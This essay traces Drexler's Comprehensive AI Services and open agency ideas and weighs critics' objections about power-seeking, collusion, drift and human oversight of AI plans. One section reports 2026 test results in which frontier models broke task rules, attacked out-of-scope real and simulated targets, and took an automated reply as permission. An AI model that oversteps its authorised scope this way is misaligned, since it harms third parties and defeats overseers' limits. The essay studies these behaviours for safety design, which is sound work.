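# From Comprehensive AI Services to open agency and guaranteed safe AI

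## The 2019 report and the objections it met

Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is an account of how artificial intelligence could match and then exceed human ability at every task without anyone building one artificial mind that does them all. Eric Drexler (2019) set it out in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report of some 210 pages, while he worked at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. On this account, general intelligence belongs to a growing collection of separate AI systems, each of which does a particular job for someone, and some of which build new systems.

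Drexler is an engineer who made his name in nanotechnology. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2019) points out in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that Drexler had earlier promoted nanotechnology as precise manufacturing rather than self-replicating machines, much as he now promoted services rather than a self-improving superintelligence.

Later designs took up parts of the idea. In December 2022 David "davidad" Dalrymple published the Open Agency Architecture, a plan to deploy an AI system only after formally verifying that it meets agreed safety conditions. In February 2023 Drexler proposed the similarly named open agency model, which concerns the division of labour in an organisation. Separate roles propose, choose, execute and oversee plans, and humans do the choosing. Guaranteed safe AI is a wider family of designs, including Dalrymple's, that aim for a quantified assurance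 of safety.

### The superintelligent agent

Drexler wrote against a picture of advanced AI that the mathematician I. J. Good sketched in the 1960s. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so would set off an "intelligence explosion" that left people far behind. By the time Nick Bostrom, Drexler's colleague at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014, the usual worry was about a unitary agent, a single system that holds goals, makes plans and acts on them.

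Theorists give such an agent a utility function, a rule U that assigns a number to every possible outcome. For each action a open to it, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome o by the probability that a leads to o, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest total:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Problems arise when U covers the whole future of the world, because money, computing power and protection from being switched off then become useful for nearly any goal. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking around 1990 that a machine trying to play perfect chess might adopt the subgoal of turning the universe's resources into computers.

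Drexler complained that people had taken this model from an idealised human decision maker and then mistaken it for a model of intelligence in general. Even without human values and human limits, the model still includes a mind that makes the decisions. Bostrom had warned readers not to imagine AI as humanlike, because human minds form a tiny cluster in the space of possible minds. Drexler answered that minds of any kind form a tiny cluster in the larger space of intelligent systems.

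John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices meet a few reasonable conditions must act as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Their theorem seems to favour the older picture, in which any sufficiently intelligent system ends up as a maximiser. Drexler replied that the conditions are very weak. A system meets them if it does nothing, values all outcomes equally, or acts only once and so cannot contradict itself. A translation program can draw on enormous knowledge of the world without having any preferences about the world's future.

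Besides, the theorem concerns single agents, and a group of rational agents need not maximise anything. Theorists have no standard way of adding up the members' utilities, the members can compete with or criticise one another, and a client can choose which one to consult. A collection of capable AI systems therefore does not have to be one big agent, though it might turn into one. Drexler considered the unintended emergence of troublesome agent-like behaviour a real concern.

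### Services, and the service of building services

Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client, who may be a person or another program. Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, specifies that a service delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time. Much of the safety case depends on those bounds. Translating a document is a service, and so is designing an aircraft, though the design service would call on many narrower ones, as commercial software already does.

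One objection is that a collection of specialized services cannot amount to general intelligence, because there will always be some task for which nobody has built a service. Drexler's answer is that building a service is itself a task. If some services can take a new request, work out what the client wants, propose designs, and train and test a system, then the collection can acquire new abilities on demand, and no single service needs to have them all. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, his slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico on 3 January 2019, Drexler (2019) explains that "comprehensive" in CAIS fills the role of "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI).

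He also separates learning from competence. People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly and an expert intelligent because of what she can do. One word covers both because the two go together in humans. But if a drug stopped the expert from forming new long-term memories, she could still solve hard problems, and people would still call her intelligent. AI developers routinely separate learning from competence when they train a system, freeze it and release a version that does not change as it works. They can also pool the experience of many copies and distribute what was learned as a download. The separation matters for control because developers can test a frozen system before they release it, whereas a system that keeps changing may drift away from the version they tested.

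Shah thought this missed the concern, because safety researchers worry about systems that keep learning or planning while in use. Even a system that has finished training might run its own planning process if it had access to external memory. He has a point, since developers choose to maintain the separation and could stop doing so.

The report treats the intelligence explosion similarly. It assumes that advances in AI let people automate more and more human tasks. AI research consists of such tasks, so advances in AI will automate it too, and each gain will speed up the next. Drexler could point to early examples from 2017, by which time researchers were using automated search to find better network architectures and training algorithms, although people still had to define what the search ranged over. In Drexler's account, this feedback runs through a whole field of loosely connected work,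 where separate systems might search for architectures, build benchmarks or design chips. A system can build a better one without changing itself, unlike in the older picture, where the feedback happens inside a single machine that rewrites itself.

Drexler also argues that a machine that could improve itself into a superintelligence would have to be good at AI development before it became good at tasks such as planning a seizure of power. Its makers would therefore have a powerful development tool before they had a dangerous agent, and they could use the tool for ordinary research. He sees no practical reason to confine that ability to an opaque system, since engineers generally do better with separate components that they can test.

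Drexler thought that automated research could proceed at a pace with no obvious limit, and he warned that familiar harms, such as misuse and economic disruption, might arrive sooner than people expected. Readers could easily miss this. In his *Book Review* of the report, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) wrote that human researchers would still have to apply the services' insights and build the new systems, and that automating every part of AI research would be nobody's first choice. Drexler, however, had called nearly complete automation of that research a natural consequence of taking advanced AI seriously.

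In Drexler's account, agents are optional products. A development service can supply a stable agent fitted to the task when a customer wants a system that acts in the world. Drexler denied that anyone needs an open-ended agent that modifies itself. Armies, firms and hospitals want AI for particular jobs, none of which requires every ability at once. Alexander compares this to the way engineers built the car, the crane and the gun separately, whereas evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body.

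Drexler conceded that advanced services would make general agents easier to build, and he saw no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. He expected scientific curiosity and long-standing ambitions to draw people towards general agents regardless of the practical case for building them, and he thought somebody would probably build them unless others actively prevented it.

Part of this thinking dates from a 2015 paper in which Drexler asked how people could safely use superintelligent problem-solving before anyone knew how to control a superintelligent agent. He proposed shrinking an AI system to the smallest size at which it could still learn, teaching copies of it narrow subjects while measuring and limiting the information they received, and combining the resulting specialists into low-risk tools.

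The 2019 report's examples also reflect its date. It appeared a month before OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early example of what researchers now call a foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. When Drexler and his first critics were writing, different tasks still generally required different systems. That August, Alexander could still describe Google Translate and AlphaGo as two different AIs.

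### Forecast and recommendation

Drexler predicted that AI will develop as a widening range of services, and he recommended that developers keep to that path. A reader can accept either the forecast or the recommendation without the other. In his slides, Drexler describes the model as "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive".

Drexler based the forecast on how AI development already worked. Researchers were building systems that translated, steered cars or recognised faces, and were increasingly using AI tools to do it. He saw no technological break that would force them to change this method on the way to superhuman ability. He based the recommendation on safety, because developers who keep systems separate can make them compete, have one criticise another's proposals, and test components one at a time. He thought it fortunate that the forecast and the recommendation agree, since developers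 will more readily adopt a safety strategy that fits the direction their field is already taking.

The position is most vulnerable in its reliance on the forecast that developers would build services anyway. If the forecast is right, they give up almost nothing by following the recommendation. If single agents turn out to be cheaper or better, developers who stick to services do give something up, and somebody has to persuade or compel them to do so. Evidence against the forecast therefore makes the recommendation harder to carry out but does not refute it.

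Among the early readers, Shah took the report mainly as a prediction and accepted about half of it. He expected services to come first and more integrated systems to replace them gradually. Ngo found it most valuable as a research agenda and was sceptical of it as a prediction about the period that worried him most. Drexler later wrote in *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years* (2023) that he had meant to add to the concern about agents, not to displace it.

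### The objections

Ngo summarized his doubts as a trade-off. More powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Nate Soares was blunter in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). Replying to an imagined Drexler, who he admitted might misrepresent the real one, Soares wrote that either the services miss the heart of intelligence and are irrelevant, or one of them contains the whole problem of alignment, which is getting an AI system to pursue what people intend.

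The particular objections are these.

1. General systems will beat collections of narrow ones. Shah (8 January 2019) argued that in deep learning, training one system from end to end tends to work better than a structured approach, and Ngo (12 January 2019) added that many complex tasks do not split into parts that humans can specify.

2. Users will want agents. Ngo (January 2019) expected firms to drop humans from the loop once they could no longer improve on the AI's advice, and Alexander (27 August 2019) expected pressure to build agents because a service that only hands plans to a person achieves less.

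3. The whole may behave like an agent although its parts do not. Ngo (January 2019) pointed to the overseer service that would have to combine the others for large new tasks: it would probably need broad knowledge and long planning horizons, and if it had goals it could use the other services to pursue them.

4. The parts may collude, which is to say cooperate to deceive or work against the people relying on them. Drexler (2019) himself recorded an argument behind this worry, without naming who had made it, and gave section 20 of his report to the subject: very capable agents that share knowledge and objectives would converge on the same reasoning, so they could not act as independent checks on one another.

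5. Others will build dangerous agents anyway. Wei Dai, commenting under Shah's summary of January 2019, asked why nobody would assemble an agent out of services as soon as they could, which would leave no time to prepare defences, and Ngo (January 2019) doubted that global coordination would stop them.

6. The report gives no design that anyone can check. Nobody put it in quite those words, but Ngo (January 2019) feared that a fuzzy notion of "service" had replaced the fuzzy notion of AGI, and when Wei Dai asked how one would implement a service that judges how disruptive a new technology will be, Shah answered that he could not really explain it.

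## Bounded tasks in place of open-ended goals

Drexler's claim that very capable services could be safe depends heavily on people giving them bounded tasks. If a task has an end, a system whose only goal is that task gains nothing from influencing what happens afterward.

### What makes a task bounded

A bounded task has limits on time, resources and scope, after which the work ends. For example, someone might ask for a bridge design by Friday, with a fixed amount of computing and access only to the site survey. Drexler adds that the measure of success should also penalise the system for the resources it uses and for any unintended effects that people would care about. Limits alone only ensure that the system gains nothing from distant effects. With the penalty, harmful effects lower its score, so a system that is better at optimising will do more to avoid them.

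Drexler gives all this in words. A simple way to write it down is

V = B − c × R − d × E

where B is the benefit of what the system delivers by the deadline, R is the amount of resources it uses, E is the size of its side effects, and c and d are the prices that the developer puts on them. Nothing after the deadline adds to B, though E needs to include damage that only shows up later. The developer can set c far above what the computing really costs if a higher price makes for a safer system.

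A bounded task is different from a narrow skill. Minsky's imagined chess machine has a very narrow skill, and the game ends, but an instruction to play the best possible game doesn't limit the resources the machine may use to win. Translation, by contrast, draws on very broad knowledge but is finished once the sentence has been translated.

Bounded tasks can also be long. Designing a spacecraft takes years but can still have a budget and a specification. Drexler's examples of dangerous assignments include one that could go wrong in an afternoon. A system with internet access and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts might bet on a fall in share prices and then crash a power grid.

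Bounding a task does not limit how capable the system doing it can be. A system much more capable than any person could work on a bounded task, and even a crude trading program could run forever on an open-ended one.

The 2019 report also argues that optimisation will limit the systems' abilities, but this argument has held up poorly. Drexler expected developers to remove unused abilities because they cost money, so an efficient translation system would be as incapable of planning a route as a race car is of carrying a busload of passengers. Today one foundation model can both translate and plan routes. Keeping a system's work bounded therefore depends much more on the limits set in its assignment.

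### Why a bounded goal gives little reason to seek power

Drexler built his argument from two ideas in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The orthogonality thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate goals. Bostrom's examples of intermediate goals were self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

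People usually cite the orthogonality thesis as a warning that a brilliant machine might pursue something worthless or terrible. Drexler noticed that it equally allows for a brilliant machine whose goal is to translate one sentence. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A system at any level of intelligence can have a goal of limited scope and duration.
2. Under such a goal, gaining power or surviving past the end of the task brings no benefit and wastes resources.
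3. People can get practically everything they want from AI through tasks of this kind.
4. So high capability does not by itself bring power-seeking, and people can have the capability without it.

The claim about benefit depends on the agent's final goals concerning the future, a condition Bostrom himself attached. Google's translation system had no goal beyond translating the current sentence, and making it more intelligent would not have given it one.

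To show that bounded tasks are enough, Drexler divided the work of providing a service into smaller jobs: consulting the user, choosing and configuring a system, supplying it with resources, monitoring its quality and eventually upgrading it. Each of these jobs can have a budget and a deadline, and so can developing a new service. Drexler found it hard to think of human goals that would be better served some other way, except the explicit goal of optimising the world.

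*Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, follows the philosopher Dmitri Gallow in separating two claims that people often conflate: that power is useful for a relevant range of goals, and that superintelligent agents will pursue it. Drexler's argument disputes the first claim. If power doesn't help with translating a sentence, there is no need to ask whether the translator is rational enough to pursue it. The post concludes that instrumental convergence may hold only weakly, or may not apply to the goals advanced AI is likely to have, though it also describes pressures towards agents that seek power.

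Drexler acknowledged that a world full of AI services would, as a whole, gather resources and improve its technology. Self-driving cars avoid crashing, security services protect other software from tampering, and competition keeps making hardware better. He called these tendencies tropisms, like a plant's growth towards light, and said that treating them as the will of a superintelligence would be like attributing a will to the economy. He is right, but an economy can do a lot of damage without a will, and his own list of ways for AI systems to acquire resources includes theft and fraud.

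### Bounds in the later designs

In Drexler's open agency model, whoever carries out a plan works to a budget and a schedule. Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture puts a time limit on the policy, the rule the deployed system uses to pick its actions.

Drexler returned to the underlying argument in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (November 2025) and in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026), which brings together two years of his articles. He now said more about where drives come from. Every intelligence known before AI had evolved, and organisms that failed to preserve themselves left no descendants. Developers optimise models to perform tasks, and the training objective does not include a model's own survival. Drexler says a model can reason very well about self-preservation without being organised around it. He admits that the title of the 2025 essay leaves out some important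 qualifiers.

In the 2026 essay, Drexler grants that a system persistently pursuing an unbounded goal would favour acquiring resources and preserving itself, and might get around constraints to do so. But he disputes that high capability requires such a goal. He thinks whether a system has one depends on how people design it and structure its tasks.

Drexler also states the case for bounded tasks more strongly than he needs to. He writes that bounded tasks do not produce convergent subgoals, and that optimisation means using fewer resources. That is true when resource use counts against the system. He also writes that the problem of corrigibility, getting a system to accept correction, does not arise when plans include plans for revising them. This works if the system treats revision as part of its task, but a system that pursues only the original task may treat revision as an obstacle.

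### Where the argument has gaps

Suppose a system's only goal is to finish a task by the deadline, and it has a 99 per cent chance of succeeding. A second computer would raise that to 99.9 per cent. If the computer is free, the system does better by taking it, and better still by taking a third. The deadline doesn't remove this incentive, because the extra computers do their work before it. Staying switched on also improves the system's chance of success, because it will not finish if somebody shuts it down halfway through.

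The price on resources stops this accumulation. Suppose finishing the task is worth 100 units and a computer costs 2. The second computer raises the chance of success by 0.009, which adds only 0.9 units of expected benefit, so the system doesn't buy it. In general, the system stops acquiring resources once the next one costs more than it adds. Drexler's premise that power brings no benefit under a bounded goal is therefore too strong. Power can bring a limited benefit, which a high enough price will outweigh.

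This only works for resources that the developers measure and count against the system. If the system finds a way into somebody else's computer, it gets no penalty unless the developers have counted the break-in as a side effect, and they can hardly write down every effect that people would mind. Drexler suggested training models to predict human approval, using the enormous record of what people do and what others think of it, including news, fiction and court records. Such a model could plausibly catch a break-in. But it also has to be right about cases that nobody thought of, and Drexler conceded that for tasks with broad effects, the classic problems of aligning AI with human values come back.

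A more serious problem is that the system may not have the goal it was assigned. The orthogonality thesis implies that an extremely intelligent system with a bounded goal is possible, but not that training will produce one. Soares argued in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* (2023) that systems able to carry out long tasks will tend to behave as though they want things, meaning they keep steering towards some outcome despite obstacles. He added that this outcome need not be the one their developers trained them to achieve. If he is right, a project could have a sensible budget and deadline while the system working on it pursued a different goal to which those limits did not apply.

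The philosopher Maarten Boudry takes Drexler's side in *What Does AI Want?*. He says that evolved creatures have an impulse to survive and drives that hold in every context, while digital systems have narrow goals that depend on context. A language model does nothing when left alone, but that does not settle much about a model that somebody has set to work for a week with a set of tools. Boudry also says that these systems want nothing beyond what people programmed into them. This is an odd description of training, because developers of large models choose the training data and the rewards but have to test the result to find out how it behaves.

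Drexler acknowledges this problem in a note to the 2026 essay, which lists several remaining risks. They include reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what people intended, and deceptive alignment, where it only appears to share its developers' aims. He calls these engineering and governance problems rather than inevitable consequences of capability. That is reasonable, but the argument from bounded goals then shows only that these problems might be solvable.

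Selection among systems could cause trouble even if every training run went well. Drexler conceded in 2019 that evolutionary pressures can turn lesser cognitive systems into powerful agents, since this is how humans came about. He also observed that the best way for AI systems, like other software, to avoid being scrapped is to be useful. If companies repeatedly copy the versions that customers keep using and drop the rest, some versions will last because they do the job well, and others because customers find them hard to give up. The surviving versions may be rather good at persisting, although nobody gave them that goal. Drexler's later point that developers optimise models for tasks applies to training, but not to this selection by the market.

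People may also not want to stick to bounded tasks. Drexler's report mentions XiaoIce, a chatbot trained partly to maximise the length of its conversations, a goal with no natural stopping point. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a product called dots as "always-on agents built to handle everything". Such an agent could work through a queue of bounded tasks, each with its own budget, but somebody would still have to set the bounds, and customers presumably like the product partly because they don't have to.

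### Staying within scope in 2026

Current AI systems do not always stay within the bounds people set. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published several findings on this in 2026, all from cybersecurity tests. In July it reported on tests in which models had to find hidden strings inside simulated computer systems while following clear rules. All five models broke the rules at least some of the time, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 67 of 475 runs (14.1 per cent), and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, at 7.8 per cent. Some of this behaviour was only taking shortcuts, but some of it was explicitly prohibited by the rules.

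AISI later disclosed that agents in its own tests had acted against real targets. It reviewed 122 runs with live internet access and found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI had meant the agents to attack only a simulated network. OpenAI says the instructions identified that network and named several systems as off limits, but did not explicitly tell the agents how they could use the open internet. AISI considers this gap in the task's written bounds a possible contributing cause.

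On 28 September, AISI published results from simulated tests that looked for supply chain attacks by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In these attacks, an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none.

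AISI tested Astra before its public release and switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block this kind of activity, so the figure is not an estimate of how often the released product would attack anyone. AISI considers the main limitation of the results to be that a model may behave differently if it spots signs of a simulation. But AISI thinks Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

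AISI also tried clearer instructions that limited the task to a list of local systems. According to Help Net Security, Astra still sometimes carried through an attack on simulated internet targets, so unclear instructions cannot be the whole explanation. Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement and sometimes took this as approval, in some cases after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. It seems unlikely that Astra had simply failed to notice there was a limit.

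The two newer models rank the other way round in OpenAI's own tests. *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra* (The Insider, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI test based on the July 2026 incident in which the company's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Astra never exceeded its authority in that test, even without the usual safeguards, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases. OpenAI also ran Astra on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks taken from its internal use, and Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Six days after publishing these results, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

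Both sets of results could be correct. A model might learn to respect limits in the situations its developers worried about and still cross them in others, though none of these tests shows that this happened with Astra. Either way, staying within scope is not a single quantity that one test can measure.

OpenAI shelved the public release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* also connects the decision with the behaviour AISI had found. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company as saying that the model performs much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but this is less reassuring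 because the company also says the model shows more signs of knowing when it is being tested.

The models need not have a lasting drive for power to behave this way. According to SecurityBrief UK, AISI explained that the out-of-scope behaviour arose because an agent persistently pursued the objective it had been given. This is a small-scale version of Minsky's chess machine, in which a system exceeds its limits to complete a finite task. These results do not refute Drexler's claim that capable systems need not have open-ended goals, but they considerably weaken the stronger claim that bounded tasks do not lead systems to seek resources or access beyond what the task allows. Drexler assumed that crossing a limit would count against the system's own objective, but stating the limit in a prompt does not guarantee that.

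People can still enforce a limit from outside by restricting what a system can access and monitoring what it does. AISI says isolated test environments and monitoring may be necessary alongside OpenAI's standard safeguards. It also warns that both could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

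## The open agency model: separate roles for proposing, choosing, executing and overseeing

People can enforce limits from outside only if the system doing the work does not also set its own budget and report on its own progress. In *The Open Agency Model* (February 2023), Drexler proposed dividing these jobs among separate roles, as a large organisation does.

Drexler asked how people could do important work with systems that "usually do approximately what humans intend", without assuming that anyone would solve alignment first. He hoped that dividing the roles would make imperfect alignment techniques more effective and their failures less catastrophic.

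At one point, Drexler's post calls the arrangement "the open-agency architecture", almost the same name as Dalrymple's plan. Drexler has since switched to "agency architecture".

### How a plan moves through the roles

In an open agency, the work goes through these steps:

1. People write down a goal and give it to the planning models as a prompt. The prompt can include a budget, a rough sketch or examples of earlier projects.
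2. Several generative models each propose different plans.
3. Separate critics compare the plans and look for flaws.
4. People choose a plan with the critics' help.
5. Agents built for particular tasks carry out the plan in small increments, each with a schedule and a budget.
6. Separate monitors report on the results, and the planners revise the plan.

The 2023 post is a little vague about who does the choosing. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler says plainly that choosing is a task for humans, with AI systems advising them about problems and trade-offs.

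Drexler took the idea for the planning step from large language models. These models produce different outputs from the same prompt, and users discard most of them, so someone who wants a plan can ask for fifty and keep one. But Drexler also noted that language models can play characters who threaten people and talk of conquering the world, and he doubted that agents made from them were the best starting point for safe AI. Still, he thought further training could adapt the models to roles in which any remaining misalignment would do limited damage.

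He also warned against assuming that each role needs a different kind of system. The open agency model describes roles and how they relate, and one large, very capable AI model could fill any or all of them. A company could use copies of the same AI model as planner, critic and monitor, but it would then have to consider whether the copies really check one another.

Drexler recommended the arrangement for projects that need many skills over a long period and that people already divide among teams, such as building a factory, deploying a communication system or developing a drug. He thought a unitary agent could efficiently and safely do jobs that one person can do alone by making quick decisions, such as driving a car or playing a board game. For the larger projects, he argued that merging planning, decisions, management and auditing into one opaque process would have significant drawbacks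 and would only appear simpler. He offered little support for this claim, and a commenter under the post suspected that a closer technical comparison might show the opposite.

### A vaccine factory

Suppose a health ministry wants a factory that can fill 40 million vials of vaccine a year. The ministry writes a prompt asking for a factory within 36 months, for no more than $120 million, on land the state already owns. It attaches the plans of two existing factories as precedents.

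Four generative models write ten plans each. Most of the forty plans break one of the conditions or repeat another plan, and simple checks remove them. Three remain:

- a new building beside a river, for $95 million in 30 months;
- a converted dairy, for $110 million in 28 months;
- a set of prefabricated clean rooms with two production lines, for $118 million in 34 months, with the first line open by month 22.

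One critic re-estimates the costs, another checks the plans against the drug regulations, and a third looks for omissions. The riverside plan turns out to lack flood defences, and adding them would raise its cost by $30 million to $125 million. The planner mentioned flooding in only one vague sentence. Drexler considers a poorly explained plan a good candidate for rejection, and the ministry rejects this one.

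The dairy would cost $8 million less than the clean rooms and would be finished six months sooner. But it would produce nothing before month 28, whereas the clean rooms would have half their capacity in use by month 22, and the ministry could still cancel the second line. The officials choose the clean rooms and divide the work into increments.

| Increment | Budget | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Site and permits | $8 million | Month 6 |
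| Building and first line | $55 million | Month 18 |
| Testing and licensing the first line | $10 million | Month 22 |
| Second line | $35 million | Month 34 |
| Reserve | $10 million | |

Different agents now draft the permit applications, order the equipment and schedule the contractors. The purchasing agent can sign contracts worth up to $500,000 and has to ask an official about anything larger. No agent has the task of getting the whole factory built, so none has a reason to push for the project beyond its own part of the work.

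In month 14 a monitor checks the supplier's shipping records and finds that the main filling machine will arrive seven months late. The purchasing agent, relying on the supplier's original confirmation, has been reporting the machine as on time. If the same agent had also checked the delivery, it might have gone on making this mistake for months.

The ministry prompts the planners again with the delivery date and the money left. They suggest waiting, buying a second-hand machine, or paying $4 million more for a different type of machine and losing two months. A critic points out that regulators would have to inspect a second-hand machine from scratch. The officials buy the different type, which reduces the reserve to $6 million, and the first line opens in month 24.

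By then a neighbouring country has opened its own factory, and the ministry needs fewer vials than it expected. It cancels the second line and keeps the $35 million. In his later account, Drexler says feedback should lead people to revise ends as well as means. The ministry has revised both, first changing the machine and then deciding it wanted a smaller factory.

### Agents and agencies compared

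Drexler compares agencies with unitary agents on four safety problems: correction, interpretability, power-seeking and alignment. His unitary agent may have open-ended goals, keep its plans secret and be powerful enough to dominate the world. Almost any design would look good compared with that, and the commenter who wanted a closer technical comparison accused him of attacking a straw man. A fairer comparison is with a unitary agent that has a prompt, a budget and an instruction to write down its plans.

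Drexler says that an agent with goals may resist attempts to correct them, while a planning model takes whatever goal is in the prompt. But people can also give a unitary agent its goal in a prompt, and either system might have picked up other aims in training, so the difference comes mostly from his unfavourable picture of the agent. Dividing the roles does make correction easier in one way. The officials in the example could cancel the second line without the cooperation of the planner that had proposed it, because they held the money and the planner could not build anything.

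Drexler's argument about interpretability is better. A unitary agent's plan may exist only inside the agent, whereas in an agency one system has to pass the plan to another in a form the second can use. The commenter replied that developers would surely make unitary agents write out their plans too. They probably would, but a unitary agent can write one plan and follow another, while an agent that receives only the written plan has nothing else to follow. This advantage does come from the structure, but Drexler admits that a plan that other machines can use may not be clear to people, and a planner could hide a bad purpose in a plan that reads well. The commenter wanted developers to examine the model's internal activity as well, whatever the architecture.

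On power-seeking, Drexler contrasts open-ended goals with tasks that have budgets and deadlines. The commenter rightly saw no reason why a unitary agent could not have a budget and a deadline too. The contrast depends on these limits, which people can set without dividing roles. But dividing roles can help enforce them. If the payment system requires an official's approval, the ministry's purchasing agent cannot sign a $5 million contract, however useful the contract might seem. This matters because models in AISI's tests sometimes ignored limits that appeared only in their instructions.

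The weakest contrast concerns alignment. Drexler says that people may have only one chance to set the goals of a dominant agent, while they can keep developing and directing the systems in an agency. But people would have only one chance because the agent is dominant, not because it is unitary. They can retrain or replace a unitary agent that is not dominant, and they might have only one chance with a dominant agency. An agency's structure does make replacement easier, because the ministry can replace a bad critic without replacing everything else, but this benefit is much smaller than the contrast suggests.

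Drexler still expects that dangerous agents may emerge, and says the systems people deploy must together make catastrophic goals impossible to achieve. He thinks people could do this without a world-dominating AI, but that it may require more coordination than they can easily manage.

### Whether the whole becomes an agent

Ngo had worried that an overseer coordinating the other services might make the whole collection behave like an agent. The open agency model divides the overseer's work among separate roles. In the vaccine project, the planners plan years ahead but cannot spend money. Spending is left to a purchasing agent, whose only task is to finish its own increment of the work.

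Whether this removes the agent depends on what an agent is. *Decomposing Agency* (2024), which grew out of Drexler's ideas according to *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, is about how agency can be split across systems. An agent needs at least four things: goals, an understanding of its situation, the ability to plan, and the means to act. A single person usually has all four, but people also rely on others for some of them. A career coach supplies planning, and a management consultant supplies both planning and an understanding of the client's situation. A web designer plans the details and does the work without needing to know why the client wants a website. The executor of a will supplies everything except the goals, which come from the person who died.

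In the vaccine project, the officials supply the goals, the planners do most of the planning, the monitors find out what is happening and the executing agents act. Together they have everything an agent needs, so the whole agency is an agent in roughly the sense that a company is. Ngo was right that dividing the roles does not prevent this. Drexler's model can still be safer if the whole agency pursues the goals people gave it and lets them change those goals.

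The open agency model depends partly on whether anyone can build a strong planner without goals of its own. People can plan for goals they don't share, as a security consultant does when she works out how to burgle a client's house. But developers might find it hard to train very good planners without also giving them some goals, and a planner with hidden goals could distort every plan it wrote.

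It also depends on the software that connects the components, which engineers call scaffolding. Suppose the ministry's scaffolding gives the critics only the planners' summary of the site survey. Even excellent critics may then never discover the flood risk. Dividing the roles gives much less protection if one role can control what information reaches the others.

### Competition, drift and resistance to change

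Commenters under Drexler's post raised further problems with how the system would behave as a whole. One argued that the components would be under immense pressure to obtain larger budgets, even if each was mostly aligned. In the factory example, a developer might train the planners by rewarding them when officials choose their plans. Planners that underestimate costs, as human contractors sometimes do, would then be chosen more often, and training would reinforce the underestimating.

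Another commenter replied that there would be enormous pressure in the other direction, because every deception leaves a record in the logs and people will stop using a model once they catch it. He compared the models to prisoners who are questioned separately, know that ten or twenty strangers are answering the same questions, and face execution if they lie. The first commenter answered that he was assuming the individual components were mostly honest and was asking about the system they formed.

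I think the reply works for flagrant lies, but a cost estimate that is 10 per cent too low looks like an honest mistake.

The ministry would have to compare each planner's estimates with the final costs over many projects and reward the planners whose estimates were accurate. Drexler's monitors could do this, but only if somebody decides to judge the planners that way.

A system can also drift in a direction that none of its parts intends. The commenter who called for a closer technical comparison cited misaligned corporations full of good people, political polarisation and the tragedy of the commons, in which herders ruin a shared pasture by each adding one more animal. Suppose the ministry builds ten factories. Over time, the planners learn that officials like short schedules, and the critics learn that officials ignore warnings about tired workers. The tenth factory might then be much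 more dangerous to build than the first, even though every component did its job and every project met its budget. Monitors that check one project at a time would miss this, so someone would have to watch the agency as a whole, and the 2023 post does not say who would do that.

The same commenter doubted that an agency's goals would be easy to change. Corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies all have many parts, and their goals can be notoriously hard to change. Even if a planner accepts a new prompt, the organisation around it may not change direction.

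Another commenter compared Drexler's roles to the sociologist Max Weber's account of bureaucracy, with its fixed areas of competence, written rules and trained officials. Weber's officials also had lifetime posts, regular pay and careers to protect. An AI system that works on one increment and then stops need not have any of these, which removes one reason for organisations to resist change. The people in the agency and the suppliers who were counting on the second production line still have that reason, because they have careers to protect.

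Easily changed goals are also not always desirable. The commenter suggested that people might want the highest levels of a civilisation's intelligence to be rather conservative. If officials can redirect an agency by rewriting a prompt, anyone who steals their passwords can do the same. The model therefore needs rules about who may change which goals, like those governments and companies already have.

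### When people can no longer judge the plans

Human choice may become a formality if plans grow too large or too hard to understand. One commenter on Drexler's post quantified part of this problem by noting that choosing one of N proposals conveys at most log₂ N bits of information about what a person wants. The ministry's final choice between two plans therefore conveyed at most one bit. Even if people could read four billion proposals, their choice would convey only about 32 bits, or 4 bytes, while a plan for an advanced task would contain at least several thousand bytes.

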